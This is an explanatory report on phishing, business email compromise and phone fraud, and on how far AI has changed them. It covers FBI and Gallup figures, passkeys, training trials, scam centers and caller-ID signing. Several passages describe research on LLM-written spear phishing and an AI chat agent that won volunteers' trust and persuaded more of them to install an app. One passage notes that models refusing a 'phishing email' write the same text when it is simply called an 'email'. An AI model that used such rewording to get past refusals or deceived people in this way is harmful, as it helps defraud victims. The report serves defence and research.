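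Much of the fraud moved from email to phone calls, which email filters can't block. The FBI groups fake technical support and government impersonation together as call-center fraud. Losses from the two were about $256 million in 2020, $1.05 billion in 2022 and $2.93 billion in 2025, nearly as much as business email compromise caused that year. Another 4,700 or so complaints in 2025, with losses of $360 million, involved account takeovers, often by criminals posing as the bank's support staff.

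Criminologists call it displacement when offenders switch methods because one has become harder. The FBI's data can't show that the same people switched, and some of the growth in losses is probably new crime that online payments made possible. But the changes in method fit displacement, since nearly all of them moved away from what filters and authentication can check. They also help explain how losses can rise while Gmail, by Google's count, stops 99.9% of spam and phishing.

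### Catching the payment

A company can also defend the payment itself. In 2015 the FBI advised businesses to require a second person's approval for any change in a supplier's bank details, and to confirm transfers by phone, using a number they already had rather than one from the email. A company can adopt these checks on its own at almost no cost, and one that skips them usually bears the loss. But the checks depend on a busy employee doing them every time, even when the request seems to come from the boss. The FBI's *2022 Internet Crime Report* still gave much the same advice.

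If the money has already gone, speed matters. In 2018 the FBI set up a team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers:

| Year | Cases | Money at stake | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,307 | $384 million | 79% |
| 2022 | 2,838 | $591 million | 73% |
| 2025 | 3,900 | $1.16 billion | 58% |

The falling percentage does not necessarily mean the team got worse. The 2025 figures include international transfers and more account takeovers, in which a thief may send 50 or more payments to different banks at once.

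In March 2025, an elderly buyer in Missouri received an email from the hijacked account of a title company, which handles property sales, and wired over $1.3 million to a bank account chosen by a criminal. The team had the bank account frozen. When a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account in April, the receiving bank questioned the transfer because of the earlier freeze, and the city's bank recalled it.

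### Why one-time codes weren't enough

Many of these frauds start with a stolen password, which is less useful to a thief if logging in also requires a code that works only once. Companies had been giving employees tokens that generate such codes since the 1980s, but consumers got the codes much later. Google offered them to all its users in 2011, sixteen years after AOHell.

Criminals had already found a way around them. In July 2006 the Washington Post reported on a fake Citibank site that passed whatever business customers typed to the real bank. The trick works because a code proves only that someone has it, not which website they meant to give it to:

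1. The victim types a password into the fake site, which passes it to the real one at once.
2. The real site asks for a code, and so does the fake one.
3. The victim types the code, and the fake site passes it on before it expires.
4. The real site accepts the login, and the criminal is now inside the account.

By the 2020s, criminals could rent tools that did this automatically. In July 2022 Microsoft described a campaign that had targeted more than 10,000 organizations since September 2021. The attackers used the hijacked mailboxes to commit payment fraud, so the phishing led directly to BEC.

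Codes still stop most attacks. Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied over 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. When a login looked suspicious, Google asked for more proof, and the researchers checked how often each kind of challenge stopped the attacker:

| Challenge | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
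|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Questions such as where the user last logged in stopped as few as 10% of the phishing attempts. The pattern in the table matches the history of BEC. The protection that stopped nearly all bulk attacks let through about a quarter of the attackers targeting a particular victim. The challenges also hindered honest users. In a sample of 1.2 million, 52% failed to sign in when challenged, though 97% got back in after a short time.

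### How a security key defeats a fake site

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. When a customer registers one with mybank.example, the device creates a pair of keys for that address, gives the bank the public key and keeps the private one. At each login, the bank sends a random number. The browser adds the address of the site it is actually visiting, the device signs both, and the bank checks the signature with the public key.

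Suppose the customer follows a link to mybank-help.example, which relays everything to the real bank. The browser asks the device for a key that belongs to that address, and the device has none. Even if it did sign, the signed data would contain the wrong address and the bank would reject it. The customer doesn't have to notice anything, and there is no code to read out over the phone.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, published the first common standard for security keys in December 2014. Google required them for its staff, and in 2018 it told Krebs on Security that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017. A company can therefore protect its own logins with keys largely on its own, but the public can't, because a key is useless until websites accept it, and websites had little reason to support a device that few customers would buy.

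A passkey works like a hardware security key, but users don't have to buy anything because the private key is stored on their phone or computer, which usually copies it to their other devices. Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose software runs most phones, computers and browsers, announced in May 2022 that they would all support passkeys. Their agreement was much like the large mailbox providers' agreement on DMARC and had a similar effect. Google said in 2024 that more than 800 million accounts had used a passkey.

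| Date | Step | Years after AOHell |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Google offers one-time codes to all users | 16 |
| 2014 | Common standard for security keys | 19 |
| 2022 | Apple, Google and Microsoft back passkeys | 27 |
| 2025 | 26% of sign-ins at nine large companies use passkeys | 30 |

The last row uses figures that the FIDO Alliance published in October 2025. At the companies they cover, which include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, 93% of accounts were eligible for a passkey and 36% had one. These companies are among the most eager adopters, so the share across the whole web must be lower, which means that passkeys had not reached half of accounts thirty years after phishing began.

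Security measures have spread faster when companies turned them on by default than when they tried to persuade people to use them. Fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used a second login step in January 2018. In 2021 Google turned it on automatically for over 150 million people, and hijackings of their accounts fell by half.

Passkeys also have gaps. Most sites keep a password or a text message as a fallback, and a criminal can steer the victim toward it or talk a help desk into resetting the account. Malicious software can steal a session after the login. A company whose staff all use passkeys can still pay a false invoice sent from the hacked email account of a supplier whose staff don't use them.

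### Does training staff help?

Employers have mostly tried to teach people to spot phishing. Many send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Two large trials tested this training.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, ran a phishing experiment for 15 months at a large company. They divided more than 14,000 employees into random groups and sent each person eight simulated phishing emails. Some of those who clicked landed on a voluntary training page, and these people were more likely to fall for later emails. One explanation is that the page made them feel the company was looking after them. Short warnings on suspicious emails helped, as did a button for reporting them, since some employees reported each new campaign within minutes.

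*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 19,500 employees of the University of California San Diego's hospital system with ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. A control group got no lesson after clicking. Trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones, and recently finishing the yearly security course made no measurable difference. The wording of the email mattered far more: about 2% clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, and about 31% on a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end, more than half of the employees had clicked at least once.

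Defenders of training reply that hardly anyone in the trials took the lessons. In the hospital trial, over three quarters of the visits to the training page lasted less than a minute. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, although people who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with. In an earlier trial at Carnegie Mellon University, with 515 people, the benefit of a lesson lasted at least 28 days. Training companies report much larger gains. KnowBe4, for example, says that its customers' click rates fall from about 33% to 4% in a year, but that comparison has no control group, and employees may simply learn to recognize the company's tests.

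The defenders of training have a point about reporting, because a company can use employees' reports to remove a campaign from everyone else's inbox. Reducing clicks helps much less. If 15% of a company's 1,000 employees would click on a convincing email without training, the improvement seen in the hospital trial would lower the number from 150 to 133, and a criminal who wants one password needs to fool only one of them.

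## How much fraud does AI already enable?

People who mentioned AI in complaints to the FBI lost $893 million in 2025, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses the FBI recorded. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of American adults, respondents thought that 12% of the scams they described involved AI or a deepfake, meaning fake audio, images or video of a real person. Neither figure measures how often criminals used AI, which is unknown because victims often can't tell and some may blame AI without good reason. The measured share is small but probably growing.

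### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI first published losses from AI-related complaints in April 2026, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it contains any reference to AI. The label applied to 22,364 complaints in 2025, about 2.2% of the total. The FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so it can't yet show a trend.

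| Crime | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
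| Copyright and counterfeiting | 63 | $10.1 million | 37.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

The table leaves out several categories, including extortion (1,764 complaints and $2.9 million) and personal data breaches (1,204 complaints and $18.8 million). Even the FBI's full list of crime types covers only about 13,500 of the AI complaints, though those complaints account for $799 million of the losses.

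Investment fraud made up 71% of the AI total. The FBI says criminals use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once, each worded differently, and to fake videos of celebrities or executives recommending an investment. Only 135 of the 24,768 business email compromise (BEC) complaints mentioned AI, though BEC seems just as well suited to it, since a chatbot can write a convincing email in a chief executive's name. An employee who receives a well-written email that appears to come from the boss has no particular reason to suspect a chatbot.

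Complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Much of that difference arises because a large share of them involved investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI. Within investment fraud the gap is proportionally smaller, with an average loss of $145,000 in complaints that mentioned AI, compared with $118,500 overall. AI may have helped criminals take more from each victim, or people who lost more may have written more detailed complaints.

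### What victims told Gallup

Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026, whether or not they had reported a scam to anyone. It estimated the national loss in 2025 by multiplying three numbers:

5.8% of adults scammed × 267.2 million adults × $4,371 average loss ≈ $68 billion

The result could plausibly be from $33 billion to $114 billion. The median loss was $500, but a few victims lost tens of thousands, so the average depends heavily on a small number of answers.

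The 12% figure comes from the 472 respondents who said that scammers had taken money from them or someone in their household. That is about 57 people, each of whom judged for themselves whether AI was involved. Taking 12% of the $68 billion isn't a valid way to estimate losses from AI-enabled scams, because the 12% is a share of scams rather than of money lost, and nobody knows whether the scams that involved AI were larger or smaller than the rest.

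The survey's funders were JPMorganChase, AT&T, Meta, Match Group, Navy Federal Credit Union, Feedzai, Netcraft, Somos, Checkr.org, the foundations of the American Bankers Association and the brokerage regulator FINRA, and M3AAWG, an industry group that works against messaging abuse. Some of them sell protection against fraud and benefit from a large estimate. Others run the banks, phone networks and social media sites that scammers use, and may face demands to pay for the losses. Gallup used a probability-based sample and published its questions and method for estimating losses, which makes the survey more credible than most industry figures.

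People reported only 13% of the scams in the survey to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. The FBI therefore misses most fraud, but its 4% share for AI-enabled fraud could still be about right if people who suspect AI was used are as likely to complain as everyone else.

### Why victims are poor witnesses

Two errors distort both counts in opposite directions. The first makes them too low, because victims can fail to notice AI. Good AI-written text looks like ordinary text, and someone who believed a cloned voice may never learn that it was fake. The FBI reports $632 million in AI-related investment losses, out of more than $8 billion in all investment losses, and says this demonstrates that many victims don't realize AI may be involved. The gap alone can't demonstrate that, because it could also arise if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

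Complainants can also make the opposite error and mention AI when it did little or nothing to deceive them. Someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" program would count, even if the scheme used no AI. The copyright and counterfeiting row suggests that this happens. Only 63 of those complaints mentioned AI, but they accounted for 38% of the category's losses. Some may be from people who objected to AI companies copying their work, which doesn't involve impersonation.

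The number of scam reports that mention AI can be the same whether criminals use it often or rarely, because some victims don't notice it and others blame it by mistake. For example, if 12 of 100 reports mention AI, criminals may have used it in 60 of the 100 scams, with ten victims noticing and two others blaming it by mistake. Or they may have used it in only eight, with six victims noticing and six others blaming it by mistake.

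Part of the gap between the FBI's 2% of complaints and Gallup's 12% of scams probably exists because Gallup asked every victim whether the scam included AI or a deepfake, whereas the FBI counts only complaints that mention AI. The FBI's total also includes crimes that aren't scams, such as data breaches.

Even a perfect count of AI use in fraud would not show how much extra money criminals stole because of it, because a criminal who used a chatbot to correct the grammar in a false invoice might have got the money anyway. Any forecast of AI fraud losses based on these counts has the same problems.

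### Counts in Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong's police have counted deepfake fraud separately since 2023. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, lists only three cases up to the end of May that year. The legislator had cited a study claiming that deepfake scams in the city rose tenfold in the first quarter of 2024, but the police had received one case in that quarter.

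In the earliest case, a gang used stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for online loans between September 2022 and July 2023. The loans came to HK$200,000 (about US$26,000), and police arrested nine people. The other two cases, in January and May 2024, cost companies about HK$200 million and nearly HK$4 million. Lo (2024) reported in the South China Morning Post that online fraud losses rose 37% in the first five months of 2024, to HK$2.2 billion, and that a police insider partly blamed two deepfake scams. If these were the same two cases, then two of 13,097 reports accounted for about 9% of the losses and a third of the increase. Counting cases can therefore make deepfakes look negligible even when they cause large losses.

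Hong Kong's largest fraud in the first nine months of 2025 was similar. Criminals used deepfakes to pose as someone the victim knew and redirected HK$145 million in virtual assets, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*.

Total scam losses have nevertheless fallen in Hong Kong and Singapore. Hong Kong's fell by 11.3% in 2025, to about HK$8.1 billion, according to the Hong Kong Police's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*. Singapore's fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, to S$410.6 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. Losses from a few types of fraud rose in Singapore, including BEC, where they almost tripled to S$57.3 million and cases rose by 68% to 262. A few large cases could explain much of the increase in BEC losses. The Singapore police mention "digital manipulation" as one of the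 methods used in BEC, alongside forged emails and hijacked accounts, but their headline figures don't separate out AI. Whatever AI added to fraud in these two cities, it was not enough to raise total losses.

### How Arup lost HK$200 million

The company in the January 2024 case was Arup, a British engineering firm. The Hong Kong government's account shows how little of the fraud depended on advanced technology:

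1. An employee in Hong Kong received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer at the British head office. It invited the employee to a group video meeting about confidential transactions.
2. The criminals had already downloaded public videos of the officer and used the images and voice to make a fake recording.
3. They played the recording in the meeting. It gave the employee instructions, but nobody on the screen could respond to a question.
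4. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.
5. The employee authorized transfers to five local bank accounts. The loss was about US$26 million.

Steps 1, 4 and 5 are ordinary business email compromise (BEC). The scammers used the video instead of the usual forged letter or email thread to remove the employee's doubts.

A phone call to the chief financial officer, on a number the company already had, would probably have stopped the payments. The FBI had recommended such calls to businesses since 2015, and they work however realistic the video is. A second approver might also have helped, but only by checking independently instead of relying on the employee's account of the meeting. The Hong Kong police also suggest asking the person on the screen to turn their head, or testing them with questions. Either test would have exposed this recording,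 though a criminal with a live face-swapping tool might pass.

Evidence about cloned voices is thinner, partly because people rarely record their phone calls. In March 2019, the head of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company, including the slight accent. The caller told him to pay a Hungarian supplier within an hour, and he sent €220,000. Calling his boss back would have stopped this payment too. He refused a later request for a second payment because a promised reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, concluded that the criminals had used voice-generating software, but the public evidence for this is mostly his memory of the voice.

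Criminals also clone voices to pose as a relative who urgently needs money. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these "distress" scams in 2025, according to the FBI. That is a tiny part of the total, though probably an undercount for the reasons above.

### Inside the scam centers

Much of the largest category, investment fraud, comes from scam centers, where groups of people work through lists of victims in shifts. These centers operate in prisons, apartments and villas as well as large compounds (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026). Police have raided many of them this year. An anti-fraud operation in 97 countries led to over 5,800 arrests and the interception of USD 293 million (INTERPOL, 2026). In October, police in Ghana arrested 19 people at a compound outside Accra, seized 303 devices and identified 117 people as suspected trafficking victims, while police in Nigeria arrested nine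 people (Martin, 2026).

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber, who investigates fraud for TD Bank, showed some of the software that scammers use. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), drawing on press reports of the talk, describes a program called Editone. A scam worker loads a victim's profile and an invented persona, and the program drafts replies. It can also clone voices, and translation software lets workers write to victims in languages the workers don't speak. Another kit, ProKYC, forges photos of a person holding an identity document and adds a false location, so that a picture taken in Nigeria appears to come from Sydney. Nigerian gangs use it to get past banks' identity checks.

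Huber stressed that the tools "help some poor person do the scamming" by suggesting the most effective replies, rather than running the scam by themselves. The raid in Ghana is consistent with this, since a gang that had automated its conversations would have little reason to hold 117 people. But gangs might still use people even if AI could do the work, because forced labor is cheap and they may not have switched yet.

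If tools like these are common, the FBI's count misses most of their use. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes it largely to organized groups in Southeast Asia that use forced labor. If all of those scams used AI in some way, AI would have played a part in at least 35% of all losses the FBI recorded, instead of the 4% in its count. But scam compounds were already stealing on a large scale before good chatbots existed, so AI would have caused much less than $7.2 billion in additional losses.

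## Do defenses for written messages hold against AI?

Defenses that check who sent a message, where its links lead or which site a login belongs to still work against AI, but those that judge the wording work much less well. AI's larger effect is to lower the cost of fraud. It can research a stranger and write that person a convincing email for three or four cents, so criminals can target thousands of people with the kind of fraud that used to be worth the effort against only a few.

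### What AI changes in a message

| What a defense looks at | Effect of AI-written text |
|---|---|
| Bad grammar and clumsy translation | AI removes them |
| Repeated templates | Each recipient can get a different text, so one report no longer identifies the other copies by their wording |
| Word frequencies | Weaker, because a fake conference invitation uses the same words as a real one |
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | None, because AI can't sign mail for a domain the criminal doesn't control |
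| Reputation of the sending domain | None, though small batches attract less attention |
| Links | None, because the link must still lead to a site the criminal controls |
| Passkeys | None, because the fake site still has the wrong address |

Personalization weakens word-frequency filters more than other defenses. Spammers couldn't guess which words were typical of Graham's mail, but a program can use someone's staff page to guess which words are typical of that person's mail.

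### Trials of AI-written phishing

In an early experiment, Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's models to write personalized emails to over 600 British members of Parliament, but did not send them. Three later trials sent emails to real people and counted who clicked on the link:

| Published | People | Ordinary phishing | AI-written | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
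| 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| 2026 | 7,741 | 4% | 10% | 24% |

The 2023 figures come from *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), in which GPT-4 wrote the emails and the experts followed a set of rules for exploiting people's mental habits. A year later, AI matched the experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited people around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. An AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed an email, usually an invitation to join a research project. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Each email cost about four cents, while the same work took 34 minutes by hand. In a fourth group, which received AI emails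 that a person had checked and sometimes edited, 56% clicked, so the checking barely raised the click rate.

Each group in the trial had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, repeats industry figures of up to 54% for AI-enabled campaigns and roughly 12% for traditional ones. Those figures match the trial's results so closely that they probably come from it rather than from real criminal campaigns.

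The largest trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), tested the staff of TU Braunschweig, a German university, during their regular phishing training. Starting with only email addresses, the researchers found public information about 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. Most of these people received a personalized AI email, which cost about three cents. A senior researcher wrote 100 more personalized emails by hand, which took seven minutes each. Everyone else received a generic email written by a person or by AI. Of the emails that arrived, people clicked on 10.4% of the personalized AI ones, 24.2% of the handwritten personalized ones and about 4% of the generic ones.

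Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization almost tripled the click rate. That probably overstates its effect, because most recipients of generic emails were employees with no public information about them, who may differ from employees with some. Generic emails also went to 600 employees who did have public information, and about 6% of them clicked. Personalized emails had about 1.8 times that click rate, though this estimate rests on only a few dozen clicks.

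Criminals today, though, could probably get more than 10% of people to click. The researchers used small models on their own hardware, partly for privacy, and in a side test ChatGPT produced better profiles. They also warned all staff about the phishing exercise a week in advance. The small models did worst with the people who had the most detailed profiles, 6.3% of whom clicked, compared with 12.7% of those with the least detailed. Given more material, the models paraphrased it more vaguely, which a stronger model would be less likely to do.

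### What filters catch

*Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint on existing phishing emails that AI had reworded. Gmail's filter classified 96.8% of 1,200 emails correctly at best and 88.0% at worst, and the number of phishing emails it missed rose from 11 to 117. Rewording therefore weakens a good filter but does not make it useless.

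The Braunschweig emails did much better than that, with the university's commercial filter flagging only one of 3,949. AI isn't the only reason, since Czybik and colleagues found emails written by people just as hard to tell from real mail. Filters have always been weak against a single well-written message to one person, and AI makes it practical to send such messages in bulk. The researchers noted that they had reused sender names, which could have helped a filter detect the campaign.

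AI can also help detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each of 381 emails was. It caught 97% of the 363 phishing emails, including every one written by a human expert, but only 81% of ordinary phishing from online databases. When asked for its reasons, it often pointed to the sender's address, which AI writing can't disguise. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. A mail provider needs a rate well below 1%, as the early spam filters showed.

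Refusals by AI models are a weaker obstacle. Heiding and colleagues found that most models would not write a "phishing email" but would write the same text when asked for an "email". *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports more difficulty, with only 88 of about 300 messages generated with ChatGPT and Llama convincing enough to keep. A criminal who runs a model on a private computer, as in the Braunschweig trial, has no provider to refuse the request.

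### More emails, more alarms

Every extra email gives the criminal another chance of a click, but it also gives the target another chance to notice. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model this tradeoff for an attacker who needs to fool one person in an organization and fails if anyone raises the alarm:

P(success without an alarm) = [1 − (1 − c)^N] × (1 − a)^N

N is the number of emails, c is the chance that a recipient falls for one, and a is the chance that a person or a program reports one.

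Suppose AI writes as well as a skilled human, so that 30% of recipients fall for an email, 0.5% report it and software detects 1%. Then a, the chance that an email raises an alarm, is about 1.5%. If the attacker sends nine emails, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^9, or 96%, and the chance that none raises an alarm is 0.985^9, or 87%. Multiplying the two gives an 84% chance that the attack succeeds without an alarm. A tenth email would lower this slightly, because the added risk of an alarm outweighs the added chance of a click.

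| Case | Fall for it | People report | Software detects | Best number of emails | Success without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 26 | 28% |
| AI writes as well as a skilled human | 30% | 0.5% | 1% | 9 | 84% |
| Same, with a better detector | 30% | 0.5% | 25% | 2 | 28% |
| Same as the second row, but nine in ten employees use passkeys | 3% | 0.5% | 1% | 36 | 39% |

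The first three cases come from Lohn and Jackson, who chose the rates for illustration. The last case applies their formula to an attacker who wants passwords, and assumes that passkeys make nine in ten successful emails useless to the attacker. In this model, a detector that catches only a quarter of the emails cancels the advantage of better writing.

That result assumes that one report lets defenders find every other copy. When each copy is worded differently, they have to search by sender, link or server instead. If they can't find the other copies, the attacker does better than the table shows.

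### The criminal's arithmetic

Heiding and colleagues estimated what one AI-written email earns by multiplying its click rate, the share of clicks that lead to a payment, and the income from each victim:

53.8% × 2.35% × $136 ≈ $1.72

By comparison, the email costs five cents and about a minute of work. Four cents pay for the AI and one pays for new domains, which the criminal needs because spam filters start to block a domain that sends too much. Reputation checks therefore still add to the criminal's costs. At the click rate from Braunschweig, the income would be about 33 cents, still several times the cost. But the 2.35% is a typical rate at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers, and the $136 is an industry estimate, so the real income could be very different.

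Heiding and colleagues found that AI made phishing up to 50 times as profitable, partly because they counted 15 minutes of labor for every ordinary phishing email. But a criminal can write one such email and send it to thousands of people. Without that labor, their ordinary email would earn about 36 cents after costs and the AI one about $1.67, nearly five times as much.

Their estimate also leaves out any work after the click. That work may be small for a stolen password, but in a scam that depends on conversation, most of the work comes at this stage. In one online catalog of scam emails offering a share of a fortune, 51% mentioned Nigeria, although many people already associated the country with scams. Herley (2012) argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that this helped the scammers. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long exchange,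 and most people who reply eventually become suspicious and pay nothing. An absurd story discourages these people from replying.

In Herley's model, answering everyone who replies is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

where d is the share of those people who will eventually pay, C is the cost of a conversation that leads nowhere, and G is the net gain from a victim.

Suppose a scammer sends 10,000 emails at four cents each. A conversation takes a worker five hours at $5 an hour, and each victim pays $1,000. The scammer can send a plausible email or an absurd one, and can use either workers or an AI that holds the same conversation equally well for $1. All the numbers are invented:

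| Email | Replies | Victims | Income | Profit with workers | Profit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 500 | 10 | $10,000 | −$2,900 | $9,100 |
| Absurd | 40 | 5 | $5,000 | $3,600 | $4,560 |

When workers hold the conversations, at least 2.5% of the people who reply must pay for the scam to break even. Only 2% of those who answer the plausible email pay, so the scammer sends the absurd one and finds five victims instead of ten. With AI, the break-even rate falls to 0.1%, and the scammer does better with the plausible email. The five additional victims are people whom the absurd story would have put off. In this example, the plausible email becomes more profitable once a conversation costs less than about $11, whether a person or an AI holds it.

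Cheap conversations weaken two defenses. People can no longer count on a scam to look ridiculous, and flooding scammers with fake victims to waste their time, as Herley suggested, does little harm to a scammer who pays $1 to talk to each one.

### Can AI hold the conversation?

The best evidence comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend or court someone for weeks and then steer them to a fake investment site. It draws on interviews, conducted between 2022 and 2025, with 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one company of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled the opening messages and friendly chat, and senior staff took over to extract the money. As Herley's model predicts, workers screened targets early, asking about their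 jobs, families and investments and dropping people who were poor or kept expressing doubts.

All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onward said ChatGPT was part of the daily work, mainly for polishing messages, translating them and drafting replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. Falling AI prices would remove that obstacle, and so would police raids that made the scam compounds more expensive to run.

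The researchers also tested whether AI could handle the friendly chat that comes before a scammer's request. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Software split the agent's messages into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, and restarted the chat after long silences. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 installed it for the AI and four for the human. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, and one described chatting with it as "almost addictive".

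This is good evidence that an AI can keep up a friendship by text for a week without being caught. Some volunteers had doubts, but nearly all of them accepted the agent's excuses. It is weaker evidence that AI beats professional scammers, who have months of practice and face punishment if they fail. The two partners recommended different apps, the volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending money.

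### Texts and chat apps

Scammers can fake the sender name on a text message, much as they can fake email's From line. A sender can often show a name instead of a number, and the phone may file the message alongside real ones from that name. In December 2021, criminals posing as the Singaporean bank OCBC texted its customers, and about 790 of them lost S$13.7 million. Singapore's telecoms regulator opened a registry of sender names in March 2022 and made it compulsory on January 31, 2023. Since then, phones have shown texts from unregistered names under the label "Likely-SCAM".

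The registry is a two-sided defense, since organizations must register their names and phone companies must check them. It went from voluntary to compulsory in less than a year because one regulator had authority over the few companies that carry the messages. The regulator reported that scams by text fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. But the starting quarter included the attack on OCBC's customers, so some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. The registry also covers only names, so criminals can still text from ordinary numbers or use chat apps.

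Chat apps rely mostly on removing accounts, which each company can do alone. Meta said in August 2025 that it had banned more than 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centers in the first half of that year. Each ban costs the scammers money. Gressel and colleagues heard that the identity documents for a social media or dating profile cost $70 to $100. Scam workers therefore try to move promising targets from those sites to encrypted apps, where the company can't read the messages.

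Scanning the messages with current tools might not help much. Gressel and colleagues tested three common moderation programs on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations that had not yet reached the request for money. None of the programs correctly flagged any of these conversations, though one of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of tax scams in the same test. Each message is simply friendly when read alone. The researchers recommend software that checks whole conversations for patterns such as quick intimacy followed by talk of investments.

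A phone can run this kind of check itself, even on an encrypted chat, because it has to decrypt the messages to display them. Google began adding such warnings to its Android texting app in March 2025, starting with English-language conversations in the United States, Britain and Canada. The warnings protect users without the sender's cooperation, but only in that app, and a scammer can ask the target to move to another app.

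## Can the phone network prove who is calling?

In the United States, slightly more than half of calls now arrive with a digital signature meant to authenticate the calling number, eight years after the industry agreed on a standard. Phone companies can't block unsigned calls because there are still too many of them, and a signature covers only the number, not the voice. Britain decided against signing and instead blocks calls from abroad that display British landline numbers. Blocking took less time to introduce than signing, but scammers seem to have switched to forging mobile numbers.

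### Why caller ID can be forged

A phone call carries a Network Number, which phone companies use to see where the call came from, and a Presentation Number, which appears on the recipient's screen. The two usually match, but a caller may have good reason to display a different number. A call center may work for several businesses, for example, and a company may want every office to show the same freephone number. *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), a decision by the British telecoms regulator Ofcom, explains that modern phone systems therefore let callers change the numbers. The Presentation Number is like the From line of an email, and a criminal can set it to a bank's number.

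The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which became US law in December 2010, banned displaying a false number to defraud someone. Like the CAN-SPAM Act, it could be enforced only if the offender was found, and the forged number made that harder.

### How a phone company signs a call

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards by which phone companies sign calls to vouch for the calling number. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed record containing the calling number, the company's name and one of three levels of confidence:

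| Level | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer may use this number |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use this number |
| C | Neither, for example because the call came from abroad |

A company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved issuers to sign calls, according to *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

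Suppose a criminal opens an account with a small internet phone company and calls a bank customer, whose caller ID shows the phone number printed on her card.

1. The phone company knows its customer but has no evidence that the customer may use the bank's number, so it should sign the call at level B.
2. The call and its signature pass through one or more other carriers.
3. The victim's carrier fetches the signing company's public key and checks that the record is genuine.
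4. The carrier weighs the level along with other evidence, such as complaints about the number, and then connects the call, labels it as a likely scam or blocks it.

The outcome depends on the companies along the way:

| Call | Signature on arrival | What the victim's carrier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Real call from the bank | A | The bank may use the number |
| Forged call, careful phone company | B | Nobody has confirmed the caller's right to the number |
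| Forged call, careless or dishonest phone company | A | A false assurance, and the name of the company that gave it |
| Forged call that crosses an older line | None | Nothing |
| Forged call from abroad | Often C | Which company brought the call into the country |
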